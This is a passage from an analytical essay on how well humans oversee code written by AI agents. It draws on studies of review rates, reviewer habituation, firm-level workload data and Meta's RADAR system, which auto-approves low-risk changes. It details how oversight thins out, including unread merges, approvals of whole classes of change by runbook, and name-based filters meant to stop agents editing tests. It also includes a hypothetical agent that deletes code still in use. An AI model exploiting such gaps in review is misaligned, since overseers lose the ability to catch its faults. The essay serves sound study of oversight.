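| A developer wrote it and merged it alone | No | 1 |
| A developer wrote it and a colleague reviewed it | Yes | 2 |
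| An agent wrote it and the operator merged it unread | No | 0 |
| An agent wrote it and the operator read it silently, then merged it | No | 1 |
| An agent wrote it and only a colleague reviewed it | Yes | 1 |
| An agent wrote it, and the operator and a colleague both reviewed it | Yes | 2 |

When a person writes a change, at least that person knows the code before review begins, which isn't true when an agent writes it. Agents' pull requests can therefore have fewer human readers than human-written ones even if both are reviewed equally often. The 30 percent of agents' pull requests with a recorded human review may have had only one human reader, compared with two for reviewed human-written ones, counting the person who wrote the code. The other 70 percent may have had none, compared with one. How often this happens depends on how many operators read the code without leaving a record, which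 public data can't show.

### Do reviewers relax with practice?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during a seven-month period in 2025. It compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. (Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict, which is why the approval rates are so far below the 97 percent for permission prompts.) The average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79, between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

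In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so smaller changes don't explain the rise either. Yu and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after a run of good experiences.

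Yu and colleagues base their main argument on the finding that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. They reason that reviewers who had only learned to trust agents more would have approved more while inspecting just as closely. But people write fewer comments on code they approve than on code they want changed. Reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if the code had improved over time, and the agents did receive updates during 2025. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

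The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but pull requests surely spent most of that time in a queue. Nobody measured how long the reviewers spent reading, so the inspection time per line is unknown.

Agarwal and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written ones. Projects may have merged agents' work unchecked while it was new, then applied their normal rules to it.

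Both trends could be real, because more changes can get a review while each review becomes lighter. Agarwal's data shows whether a merged change got any review, and Yu's shows what frequent reviewers did when they reviewed. The periods also barely overlap, since Yu's data ends around when unreviewed merges start to fall.

The rates of unreviewed pull requests are much harder to reconcile than the trends. For human-written pull requests, Agarwal and colleagues found no human review in about 14 percent of cases, whereas *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found none in 69 percent. Agents can't explain this fivefold difference, since both figures are for human-written code. Agarwal's figure covers only merged pull requests, and the studies also drew on different projects and may have counted different things as review.

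Zhong and colleagues report that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on agent-written code than on human-written code. This doesn't necessarily mean that people review agents' code more thoroughly, because the figure covers only conversations that had already started and leaves out pull requests merged without comment. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code, compared with 116,874 about human-written code.

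More rounds of review may not mean more scrutiny. An agent that answers every comment can lengthen a conversation without the reviewer checking the code more closely, and a reviewer may need extra rounds because the agent misunderstood the first request. Conversations between people about human-written code were more likely to lead to a related change in the merged code than conversations involving agents, so reviewers of agents' code may have done more work for fewer changes.

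### What reviewers trust, and whom they help

Two papers from October 2026 describe how reviewers say they make these decisions. Both report on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, evidently from the same survey. Nearly four-fifths had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked each person matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65 percent said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less. The table shows some of the other answers.

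| What reviewers said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They would block a change if they couldn't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They would approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect the tests on AI-written code, but fewer accepted passing tests as sufficient. Their caution makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, because an agent that assumes `parcel_weight` has no callers outside `shop` will write tests with the same assumption. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Respondents also ranked running the code higher, and reading the description lower, among the things they spend time on.

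Of the 158 people who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 40.5 percent mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as undocumented rules or effects elsewhere in the system. This was their most common complaint, and the parcel fault matches it. A reviewer reasoning through critical cases would catch the fault only if they thought of overseas parcels as one of them.

These answers are hard to reconcile with a sample in which 79 percent of merged pull requests showed no feedback loop. Respondents may have described how they would like to review rather than how they do. The survey also recruited some of them from people who had posted at least one review comment in projects that use agents, so that group excluded anyone who always approves without commenting. Respondents may also have been picturing a stranger's pull request, while many merges on GitHub are probably operators accepting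 work they asked for.

In the companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), about two-thirds of respondents wanted the tests to pass before they would start a detailed review of an AI-written pull request, and 41.8 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Sixty-five percent were more likely to postpone or skip a pull request with a vague, generic description.

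Respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, even when the tests passed. With passing tests, 52.3 percent would probably accept a human's restructuring of code without further explanation, but only 19.7 percent would accept an AI's. This was the largest gap among eight types of change. Restructuring is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and tests may not detect a change. The gap was small for security-sensitive code, at 8.4 percent for humans and 5.4 percent for AI, because few respondents would accept such a change unexplained from either. Rahman and colleagues caution that the AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true gaps may be smaller.

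Reviewers also decide how much help to give. Experienced programmers have long used code review to teach newcomers, and many respondents said they explain more when they can see that the author has made an effort. When code looks like unedited AI output, they only check whether it is safe to merge. One called such a pull request "a document to audit rather than a collaboration". Another objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

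Most respondents would still give a newcomer with AI-written code a chance. More than half would first ask the person to show that they understood the change. Eighty-two percent said a professional response to initial feedback would strongly influence them, compared with 23 percent for an active GitHub profile. A polished description used to suggest that the author had thought about the change, but an agent can now produce one in seconds. A good answer to a reviewer's question is better evidence of that thought, unless the agent wrote the answer too.

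Fifty-one percent of these reviewers also said they were more likely to postpone or skip a very large AI-written pull request that nobody had broken into clear parts. Doing so protects the shared code but leaves the work undone, whereas proportional weakening assumes that reviewers read a larger change faster and approve it anyway. Open-source maintainers can ignore a stranger's pull request indefinitely, but a company that has paid for an agent's work usually wants someone to merge it, and review delays have become a separate problem there.

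## Review workload in companies after agents arrived

A company that adopts agents gets more pull requests, so its reviewers must either spend more hours reviewing or give each one less time. The best data on which happens comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper uses records from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineering teams. The records cover GitHub activity, Jira tasks, calendar meetings, and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

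Chen and Stratton have revised the paper as their data grew, and their estimates changed between versions, so it matters which version a figure comes from. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The November version, as described in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and runs to August 2026.

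### How the study estimates the effect of agents

A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of agents with everything else that changed at a firm. Chen and Stratton instead use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted agents at different times. Suppose reviews take an average of 20 hours at each of two firms. One firm adopts agents, and its average rises to 33 hours. Over the same months, the other firm, which hasn't adopted them yet, goes from 20 hours to 22. The estimated effect of adoption is

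(33 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 11 hours

This assumes that the first firm's average would also have risen by 2 hours without agents. Chen and Stratton find that plausible because the adoption date depends on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing. But the method can't separate the effect of agents from the effect of anything else a firm introduces at the same time, such as new review rules.

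In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. They also analysed the data by firm, so a firm counts as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tools. They say this probably explains why their estimates are lower than those of some other studies.

### More code, longer reviews and more objections

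The table shows the estimated effects of adopting agents. The August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper. The November figures come from Woodruff.

| Outcome | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
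| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% (from submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Jira issues resolved | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |

In the August version, the share of pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13 percent, so it nearly doubled. If a firm handled 100 pull requests before adoption, it would handle 123 afterwards, and the number with no request for changes would go from

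100 × 0.87 = 87

to

123 × 0.75 ≈ 92

The firm would have 23 percent more pull requests, but only about 6 percent more that passed without a formal objection.

The study measures finished work mainly by resolved Jira issues, because teams normally resolve an issue once its code is in use. The August estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton also used a model that predicted how long each issue would take, and found no sign that issues had become bigger. The November estimate is 13.7 percent, just above the August limit. Better agents, five more months of data or the different set of firms could explain the change. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise found that gains in coding shrink before they reach released software.

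Pull request size showed no significant change in the August version. The other estimates fit with this, since dividing the growth in lines by the growth in pull requests gives

August: 1.30 / 1.23 ≈ 1.06

November: 1.44 / 1.357 ≈ 1.06

The size of a change submitted for approval therefore grew by perhaps 6 percent, while the number of changes grew much more. Review time and objections both went up, whereas both should have fallen if overloaded reviewers had responded by approving code without careful review. Woodruff had written earlier that week that most teams rubber-stamp the extra code, but he withdrew the claim for these firms after reading the paper.

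Companies also moved people towards review. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. If these estimates refer to hours, then

review time per pull request: 1.434 / 1.357 ≈ 1.06

review time per line: 1.434 / 1.44 ≈ 1.00

By this rough measure, inspection time per line hardly changed. The measure is an average across very different firms, but it is evidence that companies can keep spending about as much time inspecting each line when code volume rises by as much as 44 percent.

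### Did reviewers look harder?

Review time includes the time a pull request spends waiting, so a rise of 49 or 56 percent doesn't mean that reviewers spent that much longer reading. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior engineer could approve changes on their project, and that this person looked at their work about once a week. A change there could wait six days for a ten-minute review.

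The November version separates waiting from active review, and both rose by almost 60 percent. However, even the active part probably includes a lot of waiting. If it consisted entirely of reviewers' working time, the total would have risen to

1.357 × 1.585 ≈ 2.15

times its earlier level, yet review labour rose by only 43.4 percent. Much of the active period is probably time when the author is revising the code, or when the reviewer is busy with something else before taking a second look. The labour estimate of about 6 percent more time per pull request is a better guide to reading time.

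Reviewers could also be objecting more because drafts have gotten worse. In Chen and Stratton's own model, AI can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. At a hypothetical company, 20 of every 100 drafts used to be faulty and reviewers caught 13 of them. Now 50 are faulty and reviewers catch 25. Requests for changes have nearly doubled, as in the study, but the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch has fallen from 65 to 50 percent, and the number that get through has risen from 7 to 25.

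If that many more faults were getting through, bug reports should eventually rise. The November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, which is encouraging because each developer was also producing more code. But Woodruff points out that counting bug reports in Jira is very different from counting outages, which the paper has no data on.

Some of the extra comments come from machines. By March 2026, nearly 80 percent of the firms had used AI review tools, which wrote 23.3 percent of review comments, according to Pipeline Mag. If the 35 percent rise includes those comments and there were few before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4 percent:

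1.35 × (1 − 0.233) ≈ 1.04

AI tools are a less likely explanation for the 12-point rise in requests for changes. They appeared on 10.8 percent of pull requests, so to account for most of the rise, they would have had to request changes on nearly all of those, with no human requesting changes on the same ones.

Companies' deliberate tightening of review rules may also have contributed. The same junior engineer described a new requirement that senior staff approve AI-generated code, introduced after AI-generated commits had caused outages. Such a rule lengthens the queue and probably leads to more objections, even if the code is no worse than before. Because the rule came after agents arrived, its effects would appear in the study as effects of adoption. This account comes from one of only 21 interviews, so it is unclear how common such rules are.

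Woodruff notes that Jellyfish's customers may also be more disciplined than most companies, since they pay to monitor their engineering. The study is good evidence that agents didn't cause a general collapse of review at firms like these, but it can't show whether reviewers catch the same proportion of faults as before.

### Did pull requests grow?

Most other sources report that pull requests have become larger. DX, a developer analytics company, found that the median pull request grew by 64 percent, and Meta has reported faster growth in the size of its own code changes. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, another analytics company. Among teams that used AI heavily, average pull request size grew by 154 percent and review time by 91 percent.

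The difference matters a great deal for oversight. If pull requests had grown by 64 percent at Chen and Stratton's firms while reviewers spent 6 percent more time on each, time per line would have fallen to

1.06 / 1.64 ≈ 0.65

of its earlier level. Proportional weakening predicts 1 / 1.64, or about 0.61, so the data would fit that hypothesis quite well. With flat sizes, time per line barely moves.

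The results may differ because the studies make different comparisons. DX appears to report growth over time, whereas Chen and Stratton subtract the growth over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted agents. Suppose the median rose from 100 lines to 164 at adopting firms and from 100 to 155 at the others, where engineers may already have been using chatbots or completion tools. A before-and-after comparison at the adopters would show 64 percent growth, but the difference-in-differences estimate would be only 9 lines.

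Adoption by firm also dilutes the effect. Jellyfish found in earlier research that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18 percent more code on average. If a third of a firm's pull requests were AI-assisted, the firm's average would rise by about 6 percent:

(1/3) × 18% = 6%

That is roughly the growth implied by Chen and Stratton's other estimates, and a change that small could easily not be statistically significant. Faros looked at heavy users, so any effect would be much less diluted.

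The median size of a pull request can also rise sharply while the average barely changes. For example, if five pull requests have 10, 20, 25, 60 and 1,885 lines, and the four smaller ones grow to 15, 30, 41 and 70, the median rises by 64 percent, from 25 lines to 41, but the average rises by only 2 percent, from 400 to about 408. A typical reviewer would notice this growth, though it would hardly show in a study of averages. This can't explain the Faros result, which is itself an average.

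Dates may also matter, because newer agents can take on larger tasks. DX gives no sample, period or method with its figure, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes. The Harvard result has a better-documented method, but "no significant change" across whole firms could still hold if pull requests were much larger on the teams that use agents most, where weak review would matter most.

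### Authors who haven't read the code

Company records can't show what a reviewer understood or whether the author had read the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on interviews and a survey of reviewers at a large multinational software company. Most of the 24 developers interviewed were chosen for their heavy review loads. The survey that followed went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. It ran from late July to late August 2026 and drew 2,590 usable responses, from about 9 percent of those invited.

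The table shows how often reviewers had certain experiences and, for those who had also reviewed code before AI, whether those experiences had become more or less common. The last two columns leave out people who reported no change.

| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
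| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Pull request descriptions have improved, probably because agents write them, but authors have become worse at answering questions about their own changes. One interviewee said authors explain a decision by telling him "AI just did this and I left it like that." In that case, the reviewer may be the only person who has read the code.

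A reviewer may also find it harder to decide how closely to read. Interviewees used to go more quickly through changes from colleagues with a good record, because that record was evidence of the code's quality. It is weaker evidence when the reviewer doesn't know how much of the work the colleague did or checked. One interviewee now gives every pull request the scrutiny he would give an intern's. Others said they had become mere intermediaries, writing comments that the author passed to an agent, which sometimes still got the change wrong.

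The survey doesn't support every complaint from the interviews. Interviewees described code authors who ignored feedback and repeated mistakes, but survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads see more of these problems. Some interviewees also worked on old code with unusual conventions, which agents handle badly.

Forty percent of respondents said they saw subtly incorrect code more often, while 26 percent said they saw it less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that, like the parcel change, did what was asked but failed elsewhere. It would have broken the way people viewed their email about 99 percent of the time, and the team noticed only after the change had gone in.

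The table and Chen and Stratton's finding that companies devote more labour to review can both be right, because reviewers can spend slightly longer on each change and still feel they are doing a worse job if each change takes more effort to understand. The two studies also cover different companies. In the survey, 56 percent of respondents said review drained them more than before, and 53 percent said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Feeling less thorough isn't the same as missing more faults, but the survey gives reason not to treat longer reviews as better ones.

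Reviewers also look for different things now. Seventy-one percent said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14 percent disagreed. Some were glad to leave routine faults to AI tools. Others had narrowed their focus because they no longer had time to read everything, and more than half said they now choose what to pay attention to within a pull request. A reviewer who asks whether the shop should switch to kilograms at all may prevent a bad design and still miss an error on line 140. Time per line would understate the value of that review, since much of the work is thinking about what the change is for.

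### AI reviewers haven't cleared the queue

At this company, 93 percent of respondents had seen a review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82 percent had used AI for review themselves. Seventy-eight percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent said it had made them faster.

Newman and colleagues found no link between greater use of AI review and less difficulty in keeping up with pull requests. People who used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty, with a correlation of 0.16. The most likely reason is that reviewers turn to AI when they are overloaded. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. AI review may still help, since the same people might have been further behind without it, but widespread use hasn't been enough to solve the problem.

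Checking an AI reviewer's comments also takes time. Eighty-nine percent of respondents checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid or relevant. More than half said the comments missed important issues at least half the time, and a similar share said they were too wordy or complex. Forty-six percent worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. Two agents reviewing the same change sometimes found the same problems, so a second agent doesn't always add a different perspective.

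Respondents preferred to move review work back to the author. Forty-one percent had used or seen an expectation that authors review their own changes, by hand or with an AI tool, before submitting them. Twenty-seven percent ranked this among the two most helpful measures, a larger share than for any other option. Only 18 percent had used or seen limits on the size or complexity of pull requests. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues didn't test whether any of the measures reduces faults. But self-review is a sensible response to authors who haven't read their code, provided that a person does at least some of it.

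### What reviewers say they understand

A smaller survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, asked directly about understanding. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports results from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't cope.

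Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, though some of the others may have been fairly confident. Eighty-two percent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58 percent said they understood the intent and not every detail, and another 11 percent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Reviewers don't always understand every detail of human-written code either, and the reported results include no matching figure for it.

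Sixty-eight percent also said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, which makes it hard for those reviewers to make up for limited time by concentrating on the riskiest code. Only 22 percent said their organisations track defects that reach users, so many companies would struggle to tell whether faster approvals were letting more defects through.

Companies have a strong incentive to make approvals faster. Woodruff reports that the November version of the Harvard paper projects a 57.8 percent rise in software output by 2031, followed by a plateau, if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, the projected rise is 341.4 percent. These projections depend heavily on the paper's model, but executives don't need to believe the exact numbers to want faster review. A company's average time to approval would fall whether it made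 changes smaller and improved its tests or let more changes merge automatically.

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk, low-impact changes already ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a human reviews that engineer's changes until their record improves.

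## Meta's system for approving classes of change in advance

Meta also lets low-risk changes ship without human review, on a far larger scale than CodeRabbit. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). RADAR can both approve a change and merge it, or "land" it in Meta's terms.

### Three times as much code to review

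Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. Over one year, the number of lines per change landed by people rose by 105.9 percent, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51 percent. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the increase to AI agents. Together, the two figures imply about three times as much code per developer:

2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1

If developers spent the same number of hours on review as before, they would have about a third as much time for each line. Larger changes alone would halve the time per line, as proportional weakening predicts, and the greater number of changes would cut the remaining time by a third.

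This estimate is rough because the first figure counts only changes that people landed, while the second may include changes that bots landed or that never landed. If those extra changes were small or needed no review, reviewers' workload grew less than threefold.

The pressure also led to delays. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. At Chen and Stratton's firms, review labour grew about as fast as the amount of code. Meta doesn't report how many hours its engineers spent on review, so its figures can't show whether they read faster, worked longer or fell further behind.

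### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR first checks whether a person or a bot made the change. Bots' changes come from three sources. The first is fixed transformations, which are ordinary programs that make the same edit wherever they find a certain pattern, such as a call to an outdated function. The second is bulk edits that use a language model, so the result varies from place to place. The third is RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance. It follows runbooks, which are stored instructions for one type of job, such as deleting unused code or moving a project to a new framework. At the time of the study, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without human revisions.

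| Source of the change | Risk score required | AI review of each change | What people or rules vet beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | None | No | The transformation itself |
| AI-generated bulk edit | Safest 20% | Yes | The tool's configuration |
| Ordinary runbook | Safest 20% | Yes | The runbook and its 60-day record |
| Trusted runbook | Safest 50% | Yes | The runbook and its 60-day record |
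| Person | Safest 5% | Yes | The author's role and experience |

These are the usual thresholds, but organisations within Meta can set their own. One organisation had loosened its threshold for bots so far that the risk score had almost no effect, and it relied on the AI reviewer instead.

RADAR then applies its eligibility rules. It excludes open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and code that needs additional reviews. Human authors must have a suitable job or have written enough recent changes, and they must be linked to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding to problems.

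Next, the risk score ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident (a serious fault in a live service). A threshold of 5 percent lets through only the 5 percent of changes with the lowest scores.

If the score is low enough, an AI reviewer reads the code and compares each edit with lists of safe and risky types. The safe types include formatting, comments, extra tests and the removal of unused code. The risky ones include logic errors, security holes and major restructuring. To approve the change, the reviewer must find only safe edits and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't say how often the reviewer is right when it reports an 8, so readers can't tell from the threshold how reliable the approvals are.

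Automated checks, such as the project's tests, must also be in an acceptable state. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related project in which Meta uses language models to write "just-in-time" tests that catch bugs before a change lands.

A bot's change that passes every check lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. In ordinary review, a change lands only after somebody approves it.

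Human-authored changes go through two stages. A change that passes the first can land immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues don't list, and a change that meets them needs no human review. The author can choose to wait for a human reviewer anyway. But the paper acknowledges that "human-authored" changes may contain AI-written code. If the author hasn't read that code, it can land without anyone having read it.

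### Where the risk score came from

Meta developed the risk score to relax its code freezes, periods when it stopped most changes to avoid outages. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. At first, experts listed the most sensitive parts of the code, and Meta restricted changes in those parts. On historical data, this method would have flagged 27.3 percent of changes and caught 38 percent of the outages. A statistical model flagging the same number of changes would have caught 60.8 percent.

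Meta then used the model over a winter holiday period. The model flagged 16 percent of changes, and about a third of those still landed after the developer gave a reason. Developers landed 42 percent more changes than in the previous year, with 52 percent fewer outages. Other things may have changed between the two years, but the model at least let much more work continue without obvious harm. Meta (2025) reports that during a major event in 2024, developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have stopped.

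The early model used about a dozen facts about each change, including the number of files, the author's experience and whether the same files had been involved in earlier incidents. It couldn't read the code, so it might flag a new comment as risky because the file had a bad history. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested language models trained on past changes and whether each had caused an incident. The test covered 181,052 changes that one organisation within Meta closed between July and early October 2023. Of these, 305 (0.17 percent) had caused an incident. The best model ranked 42.3 percent of these 305 in the riskiest tenth of changes and 88.5 percent in the riskiest half.

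The labels in this data are unusually good because Meta's experts investigate each incident and identify its trigger. In most research on predicting bugs, researchers have to guess which change caused a problem.

However, the changes in the training data had already been through Meta's normal process, including human review. Suppose engineers often make mistakes in a certain kind of change, but reviewers nearly always catch them. Few of those changes would have caused incidents, so the model would learn to rate them as safe. If Meta then stopped reviewing them, the mistakes would start to get into the codebase. The score predicts the risk of changes that people have reviewed, but RADAR uses it to decide which changes can skip human review. The AI reviewer might catch the same mistakes, and RADAR's low incident rate suggests that this hasn't caused serious problems so far.

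### One approval for thousands of changes

When Meta approves a transformation or a runbook, a person makes one decision about a whole class of changes, most of which don't exist yet. Meta limits how many changes each runbook can land in a day, and the highest limit is 2,000. Over 60 days, a runbook at that limit could land

2,000 × 60 = 120,000 changes

If an engineer spent ten hours vetting the runbook, the review time would average 0.3 seconds per change. By that measure there is almost no oversight, though the average should be interpreted differently for a fixed transformation than for a runbook.

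A fixed transformation does the same thing every time. Suppose the online shop wants to rename `parcel_weight` to `parcel_weight_kg` in 500 places. An engineer who reads the short renaming program knows what all 500 edits will look like, and probably learns more than a reviewer who skims the edits. The engineer still has to think of unusual cases, such as a settings file that contains the old name as plain text. Any mistake in the program will recur wherever the pattern appears.

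A runbook's instructions stay the same, but the agent writes new code each time, so an engineer who has read them knows what the agent should do but not what it will do in any particular file. Suppose a runbook says to delete functions that nothing calls, and the agent searches only the `shop` folder. It finds no callers for a function that is used only by the overseas postage script, which is in another folder, so it deletes the function. The diff looks like the removal of unused code, which is on the AI reviewer's safe list, and the tests pass because none covers overseas postage. A company with Meta's tools would probably catch a case this simple, but whether code is unused always depends on code outside the diff.

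Meta therefore also looks at each runbook's record. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents and had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. It must also have landed a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues don't give. That number matters because incidents are rare. Take a runbook that makes ten changes a day and is exactly as risky as the average change in the 2023 data. Its chance of getting through 60 days without an incident is

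(1 − 0.0017)^600 ≈ 0.36

More than a third of such runbooks would have a clean record by luck. A runbook would need to make about 1,800 changes without an incident before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was safer than average. A clean record is much better evidence of safety for a runbook that makes hundreds of changes a day than for one that makes ten.

The record also depends on people having read the earlier changes. Once most of a runbook's changes land unread, human reviewers have few chances to reject them, so a low rejection rate is weaker evidence that the changes are good. Reverts and incidents still count, but only if somebody notices the fault.

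Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the testing system without human oversight. The aim is sensible because tests are one of the checks on everything else, but a filter on names would miss a runbook that edits tests without having one of those words in its name.

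The change from grams to kilograms would probably still go to a human, because it alters what the program does and touches 12 files, which tends to raise the risk score. The human would review the same 180 correct lines as before, perhaps with more time to think about them.

### One fiftieth of the incidents

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, with a peak of 25,000 reviews a day. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

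Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents. If ordinary changes caused incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17 percent, RADAR's changes would have caused about 18, compared with about 900 for the same number of ordinary changes. Statistical tests in the paper rule out chance as the explanation. The bigger problem is that RADAR chooses changes because they look safe, and the tests don't account for that.

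The paper's own description of the risk score shows how much this matters. It gives the example of a score that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Suppose there are 100,000 changes and 100 of them cause incidents:

flagged: 60 / 10,000 = 0.6%

unflagged: 40 / 90,000 ≈ 0.044%

The unflagged changes have about one thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged ones even before RADAR's AI reviewer looks at them. If Meta had sorted its changes by this score and reviewed both groups the same way, the low-risk group would still have looked about 13 times safer.

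Abreu and colleagues' measurements give smaller but still large differences.

| How the score divides the changes | Incidents in the riskier group | Incident rate of the safer group, compared with the riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% and the rest (example from 2026) | 60% | About 1/13 |
| Riskiest 10% and the rest (2023 data) | 42.3% | About 1/7 |
| Riskiest half and safest half (2023 data) | 88.5% | About 1/8 |

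None of these divisions matches RADAR exactly, because its thresholds vary by source and the changes it didn't handle include some safe ones. As a rough guide, the score alone could make RADAR's changes look 7 to 13 times safer. Reaching 50 times would take a further factor of roughly four to seven, which the score doesn't explain.

Better review may be part of the explanation, but so may RADAR's other filters. RADAR excludes several kinds of sensitive code and favours edits such as comments and formatting, which can hardly cause an incident even if they are reviewed carelessly. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes but caused incidents only a fiftieth as often. When they went wrong, the result was usually minor, which also suggests that RADAR picks changes that can do little harm.

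The way Meta calculated the rates may also flatter RADAR. It divided by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, although RADAR didn't land 38 percent of them. Some of those may never have landed at all, in which case they couldn't have caused an incident. If every incident and revert came from the changes that RADAR landed, the rates per landed change would be higher by a factor of

535,290 / 331,720 ≈ 1.6

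The incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate a little over half. The error could also be in the opposite direction, because changes that RADAR sent to humans and that later landed were probably riskier than the ones it approved.

Meta's analysis of incidents avoids the selection problem. Its experts examined every known incident, and a footnote appears to say they judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. These experts were Meta's own staff, and they were judging what a hypothetical reviewer would have noticed. But faults usually look more obvious in hindsight, which should have made the experts more likely to blame the lack of review.

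A randomised trial would be better. Meta could have human reviewers first check a random half of the changes that RADAR was ready to land. But at the rate estimated above, 100,000 changes would produce only three or four incidents, too few to detect even a doubling. The trial would need to use reverts, bugs found later or planted faults instead.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They note that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, that some reverts are only precautions, and that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident. Their throughput figures also don't measure the value the missing human reviews would have added.

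### Loosening the threshold

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. The paper doesn't say which changes this affected, but trusted runbooks are the only source it lists at 50 percent. Relaxing the threshold could have shown how quickly safety declines as RADAR takes on riskier work.

The results don't allow that comparison. After the threshold changed, RADAR approved 60.31 percent of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues give no figure for the period before. For safety, they repeat the ratios of one third and one fiftieth, which cover all 535,290 changes from both periods. If each period had half the changes, the combined incident rate would be about one fiftieth that of other changes even if it had been one hundredth under the old threshold and one thirty-third under the new one.

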